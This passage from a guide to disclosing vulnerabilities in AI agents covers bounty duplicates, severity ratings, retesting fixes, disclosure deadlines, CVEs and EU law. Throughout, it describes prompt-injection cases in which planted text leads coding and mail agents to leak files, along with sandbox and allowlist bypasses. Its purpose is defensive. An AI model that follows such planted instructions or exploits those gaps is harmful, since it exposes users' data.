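New evidence generally belongs in a separate report when the fix the company already plans would not stop the new example. If the mail assistant's maker is adding the missing approval prompt, a leak of a more sensitive file through the same gap belongs in the original report. A leak through an image that loads without approval needs a different fix, so it belongs in a separate report.

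Under HackerOne's standards, a bypass of a completed fix also counts as a new report and earns a new bounty, even when the company only filtered out the original attack and a different input has the same effect. HackerOne forbids researchers from saving up such variants, so anyone who knows several should submit them together. However, Anthropic pays a single bounty for multiple vulnerabilities that share an underlying issue, and HackerOne lets a programme's documented exceptions override its standards.

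Those two rules could easily conflict over prompt injection. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of giving the agent only the tools it needed. He thought the attack would still work in principle, although he hadn't tried a full bypass. If somebody found one, HackerOne would count it as new, but Anthropic could argue that it had already paid for the underlying issue. HackerOne's approach seems fairer, because Anthropic chose the narrow fix and should bear the cost if it fails.

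A similar question arises when the flaw Rehberger reported appears in another product. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that in January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that files could leave Claude Cowork, an agent that works in folders the user connects, by the route Rehberger had reported. HackerOne recommends a full reward when a later report covers a clearly separate product and changes the company's understanding of how far a problem extends. If one change to the list of allowed addresses would fix both products, HackerOne recommends treating the later report as a duplicate or paying much less for it.

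Disputes about duplicates are particularly hard for researchers to win because they usually can't see the earlier report. Anthropic marked Guan's later report about Claude Code's network sandbox as a duplicate, which displeased him, according to SecurityWeek. A triager can help by giving the date of the earlier report and confirming that the same fix covers both.

### What would justify a lower rating

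Evidence can also lower a rating, so a researcher who asks for a second look takes some risk. In the mail-assistant case, the recording might show the user approving a clear prompt. The supposed price list might lack the canary's reference number, which would suggest that the model made the list up. Or the attack might depend on a file name that no outsider could learn, which would reduce the score from 7.5 to 5.9.

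Other common reasons don't justify a downgrade. A fix released after the report reduces the danger to users now but doesn't change how serious the flaw was in the version the researcher tested. Whether the company already knew about the flaw may affect who gets paid, but it doesn't change how much damage an attacker could do. Requiring an account doesn't justify a downgrade either if anyone can sign up for one. Under HackerOne's standards, programmes should record this as no privileges required, which would keep the mail assistant's score at 7.5 rather than lowering it to 6.5.

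"Hard to exploit" can be a good reason to lower a severity rating if the triager identifies the difficult step. In July 2026 Google accepted two findings about Antigravity from Pillar Security as valid but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replied that the attacks only needed a developer to trust a malicious repository, which it regards as an everyday risk. If Google meant that step, its reason looks weak, because when Mindgard tested Antigravity, the agent didn't work unless the user trusted the repository.

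## Fixing the flaw and warning users

After a vulnerability is rated, users remain unprotected until the maker fixes the product and they install the fix. In agents, the fix often blocks one route for leaking data but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. Many users also stay on an older version for weeks without learning what newer versions fixed.

### What can count as a fix

The mail assistant's maker could respond to the report in five ways, and each needs its own retest.

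| Fix | Retest | How a poor fix can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Block the web tool | Try every other tool or display feature that can reach an outside address | It closes the reported route and misses another |
| Narrow permissions, for example to one folder | Try to open something just outside the limit, in every mode | The new limit never loaded, or the test never came near it |
| Add a confirmation | Act as the user and send an invented file to a new address | The prompt appears for one tool only, or hides the destination |
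| Retrain the model | Run many attempts with new wordings | The model has learned to refuse the old message |
| Change the documentation | Check whether a new user would understand the risk before accepting it | The attack still works, and few people read the page |

Restrictions on an agent often block one way of doing something but leave another open. *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026), written for the security firm Backslash, reviewed every release of Claude Code from April to early June and counted more than thirty security-relevant fixes. Users could forbid Claude Code to read a file, but its search tools still returned the contents. A company could ban an MCP server, but a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) could still load it. One malformed entry in the company's list of allowed and banned servers made Claude Code discard the whole list without a warning. Anthropic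 has fixed all three flaws, but someone who had tested only the reading tool, the main agent or a well-formed list would have found nothing wrong.

Google narrowed permissions in April 2026 to fix a critical flaw in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The agent had automatically trusted every project folder in headless mode, meaning with no person present, and had ignored the user's list of allowed commands in a mode that approves every action. *Gemini CLI* (2026), the OSV vulnerability database's copy of Google's advisory, warns that some existing jobs "may fail silently" because of the fix. A retest may therefore show no leak only because the agent has stopped working, so the tester should also run a harmless task to check. Project owners can restore the old trust with one setting, and doing so to get a broken job running again may reopen the flaw, so the retest has to use the owner's actual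 settings.

Changing the documentation is the weakest fix, though it is sometimes reasonable. Claude Code's trust prompt once did not make clear that accepting it let the agent run files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic reworded the prompt and published an advisory, which GitLab lists in its advisory database. Users who had already accepted the old prompt for a folder presumably never saw the new one.

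### Why one failed retest shows little

If a tester resends the planted message once after the maker announces a fix and nothing leaks, the flaw may still be there. An attack that worked in 14 of 20 runs would fail about three times in ten without any fix. The maker may also have added a filter that recognises only that message.

Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that an issue can disappear and reappear as the model's tuning changes. When Google's triagers can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred attempts. Similarly, a tester who can't reproduce an attack after a fix doesn't know whether the fix worked.

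Even ordinary code can pass a repeat of the old test and still be unsafe. Anthropic repaired Claude Code's guard against catastrophic file deletions in April, and again in late May because the guard missed a slightly different spelling of a protected path. A retest with the original command would probably have passed despite that flaw.

A better retest of the mail assistant would go like this:

1. Repeat the old attack as many times as in the original report, in new sessions.
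2. Run the harmless task as well.
3. Keep the attacker's goal but change the wording, the tool and the destination.
4. Test the repaired control directly, without any planted text.
5. If users install the agent, run the old and new versions on the same day.

Comparing the two versions is worthwhile because both normally call the same hosted model, so a large difference between them probably comes from the application. The comparison isn't always possible, because the vendor may have retired the old version. After one 2025 flaw that let file contents be sent out without confirmation, Anthropic retired the affected versions of Claude Code and forced them to update, according to GitLab (2025).

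### Permission or notice

Anthropic and Google both want time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but they differ on who decides when that time ends.

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to disclose even the existence of a flaw to anyone else until Anthropic gives written confirmation. The policy doesn't specify what Anthropic would be confirming (that the flaw is real, that a fix is out, or that publication may go ahead), and it sets no time limit.

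Brown and Jaycox describe Google's position as "we buy bugs, not silence". To get a reward, researchers must give Google reasonable notice and time for a fix. Google doesn't try to control which issues they disclose or how, and it will comment on a draft of the disclosure.

Google's rule seems better than Anthropic's because a researcher can satisfy it even if the company stops answering. Anthropic's rule has some justification, since the vendor knows best how many users have updated. But the vendor also has the most to gain from silence, and an open-ended wait lets it block publication. Anyone reporting to Anthropic should propose a publication date in the first message and ask for written agreement to it, because they could lose the safe harbour if they publish without agreement.

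The bounty platform adds its own conditions. Under HackerOne's default setting, reports closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable become public only if both sides agree, while resolved reports can become public if nobody objects. If a company ignores a formal disclosure request for 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days, the researcher may publish unless the programme's policy forbids it. This doesn't apply if the company has refused the request. The company therefore has the most control over reports it has decided not to act on, which are often the ones where users can expect no fix. Some programmes disable disclosure altogether, so it helps to check the setting before filing.

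### Deadlines, and flaws with no fix date

Organisations that report flaws in other people's software mostly set a date in advance:

| Organisation | When it publishes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, patch or no patch | Earlier or later for active exploitation, trivial or very serious threats, or changes to an established standard |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a fix that arrives in time | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; a 14-day grace period if a fix is nearly ready |
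| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for Critical and High flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch is out if that is sooner | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress |
| OpenAI | No fixed date; usually with the vendor's consent | Without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor is unlikely to act |

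The first row comes from CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, also publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Doing that with a Claude flaw would break Anthropic's rule against disclosing that a flaw exists.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a much stricter timetable for other companies than the company's bounty policy sets for Anthropic itself. The timetable, which replaces a 90-day deadline, usually gives maintainers 30 or 45 days after a report from Anthropic, while researchers who report to Anthropic get no date. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no strict publication dates, but OpenAI may publish if a vendor is slow to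 act. Outside researchers could reasonably ask both companies for the same treatment the companies give others.

Short deadlines work only if someone has time to write the fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Some of those reports must have been recent, so the share will rise. Still, a volunteer who maintains a small MCP server may well miss a 30-day deadline through no fault of their own.

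If a vendor considers a design flaw to be intended behaviour, it won't release a patch, so disclosure periods that start with the patch never begin. For example, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. CERT/CC's exception for established standards would fit a flaw in MCP itself, but it gives no replacement date for disclosure.

A researcher in this position can ask the vendor for two dates, one for a temporary measure (such as switching the feature off by default) and one for a public warning. If the vendor offers neither, publishing after 90 days is easy to defend, since that is the longest of the usual deadlines. The notice should describe the flaw's effect, the settings that allow it and what users can switch off, but leave out the planted text. Even a general description gives attackers some help, but they already know that agents can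 obey planted text, and users may not know that their own product will send a file out without asking.

### When several vendors share the flaw

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. A researcher who finds a flaw in an agent should first tell the maintainer whose fix would protect the most other products, often the author of a shared library. If each host has to make its own change, the researcher should write to all of the hosts on the same day.

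Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But it also asks them not to tell third parties, which could cover sending a coordinator a report about Claude. The safest course is to tell Anthropic in the first report that a coordinator may become involved, and to ask for any objection in writing.

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* suggests asking for help when a vendor stops responding. Anthropic aims to take its own findings to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, which is a sensible limit for others to adopt. A coordinator is also useful when each vendor says another is responsible for the flaw, or when there are too many vendors for one person to coordinate. But CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the severity is low or its staff are busy, so the request should begin with the effect on users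 and the list of affected products. If CERT/CC accepts, it plans to publish 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor, unless it negotiates another date.

The main danger in a shared flaw is that the fastest vendor's patch teaches attackers how to attack the slowest vendor's users. Several habits reduce it:

- Agree on one publication date before anyone releases a fix.
- Send each vendor only the logs and details for its own product.
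- Ask vendors who patch early to publish the affected versions and the effect, and to hold back the technique until the common date.
- Release the fix to a shared library and the products that contain it as close together as possible.

The third habit is a compromise, because users of the patched product also need a warning. A vendor that is close to a fix on the common date deserves a short extension, but one that has refused to fix the flaw doesn't, because its users gain nothing from waiting.

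### Why installed agents need CVEs

Claude Code updates itself by default, so an individual user on a laptop will usually get a fix quickly. Pik points out that more cautious users can be worse off, because some companies pin a version they have vetted and others turn updates off. A session that stays open for hours keeps running the version it started with. Anthropic shipped about 30 updates in May, so a company that updates every quarter can fall far behind.

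A CVE record lists the affected versions in a form that a scanner can compare with what is installed, while a changelog entry reaches only people who read the changelog. Anthropic publishes advisories for some flaws, so Pik, whose firm sells a tool for tracking installed versions, is too broad in complaining that only the changelog tells Claude Code users to update. But he is right that security teams can't follow thirty fixes in two months by reading release notes.

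CVEs fit hosted models poorly. Users can't choose the version and often can't see it, and they have nothing to install once the company has changed the model. A scanner also has nothing to check on their machines. Microsoft got CVEs for EchoLeak and SearchLeak in its hosted Copilot, so a company can still use the system for a permanent public record. But those users most need to know when data could have leaked, what kind of data it was, and what to look for in their logs, and a CVE record has no obvious place for most of that.

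### The sandbox flaws and two published CVEs

Claude Code's network sandbox is supposed to let commands reach only addresses the user has approved. It became generally available on 20 October 2025 and has since had two flaws, which are easy to confuse.

One flaw could give a user who approved no addresses a sandbox that allowed them all. An update on 26 November fixed it. The flaw has a CVE, but GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), names only sandbox-runtime, the library that Claude Code uses. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the score as 1.8, or Low, in its own *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). That seems very low for a flaw that let traffic through when all of it should have been blocked. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Aonan Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code itself, and that Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library".

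The other flaw let commands reach unapproved servers if the user's list contained a wildcard, an entry that covers every address under a domain. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic says it found this flaw itself, fixed the library in public on 27 March 2026 and shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. He told Lyons that he doesn't dispute the timeline, but he objects that there was no CVE, advisory or changelog entry. His earlier reports on three coding agents got no CVE either.

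| | Empty-list flaw | Wildcard flaw | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code's sandbox | Claude Code's sandbox | Claude Code's web-page tool | Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action |
| Fixed in | Library version 0.0.16 | Claude Code 2.1.88 (Anthropic) or 2.1.90 (Guan) | Claude Code 2.1.163 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1, Action 0.1.22 |
| Vendor's advisory | For the library only | None | 17 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
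| CVE record | For the library only | None | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 1.8 (Low) | None | 6.0 (Medium) | 10.0 (Critical) |

The record for CVE-2026-54316 is useful because it lets companies that have pinned a version of Claude Code check whether they are exposed. Anthropic had approved the whole of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish files, so Claude Code fetched pages there without asking. An attacker could plant text that used those requests to send out data. MITRE's record, *Claude Code* (2026), gives the affected versions (0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163) and the condition for an attack, which is that untrusted text reaches the agent. In its advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic told people who update by hand to install the latest version.

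The Gemini CLI case was slower. Google published its advisory in April with the maximum severity score, but the CVE record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), appeared two months later. Teams whose scanners depend on CVE numbers could have missed a critical flaw during those two months. The UAE Cyber Security Council published a government alert, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), on 29 June, five days after the CVE record and more than nine weeks after Google's advisory. The alert cites the CVE number, though this doesn't prove that the record prompted it.

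The record also covers less than the advisory. It describes an attack through a malicious settings file but doesn't mention that the list of allowed commands was ignored. Users need both documents, because someone who read only the record would know to upgrade but might not understand why an automated job then quietly stopped working.

Anthropic's reason for refusing a separate CVE for Claude Code has some merit, because two numbers for one bug would make it harder to track. But Anthropic could have added Claude Code to the existing record for the sandbox-runtime library, which would have given people who had never heard of the library a chance of finding it. A single record can list several products. Google's record, for example, covers both Gemini CLI and the GitHub Action that runs it, each with its own range of versions.

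The wildcard flaw is harder to judge, since Anthropic found it internally and most vendors fix some bugs without announcing each one. But users had set up this boundary themselves and had good reason to rely on it. Guan told Lyons that it can be reasonable either to issue a CVE or not to, but that "the advisory is a must". That seems right, and an advisory would also have made clear which version contains the fix. Without one, anyone who pins Claude Code should treat 2.1.90 as the minimum version for this flaw and check what an older copy could have sent out.

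The library's fix was also public for four days before Claude Code shipped it. During that time, an attacker who read the code could have learned about the flaw while Claude Code's users had no update to install.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* dates it to 10 December 2024 and notes that duties such as vulnerability reporting may start in September 2026, 21 months after it enters into force. By December 2027, the deadline for full compliance, manufacturers must have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy.

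Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a manufacturer to report once it learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

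A bounty report about a flaw that nobody has exploited therefore doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. CISA recorded no known exploitation of either CVE-2026-54316 or CVE-2026-12537 in June, so similar flaws would probably not trigger it today. An agent that people install almost certainly counts as a product under the Act. A purely hosted assistant may not count unless it forms part of such a product, and its maker should get legal advice before assuming the Act doesn't cover it.

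The rules that apply from December 2027 may matter more for fixes released without an advisory. Once a security update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of the flaw, the affected product, the impact and the severity. They may delay this in justified cases until users have had a chance to update, but publishing no advisory, as happened with the wildcard flaw, would be much harder to defend.
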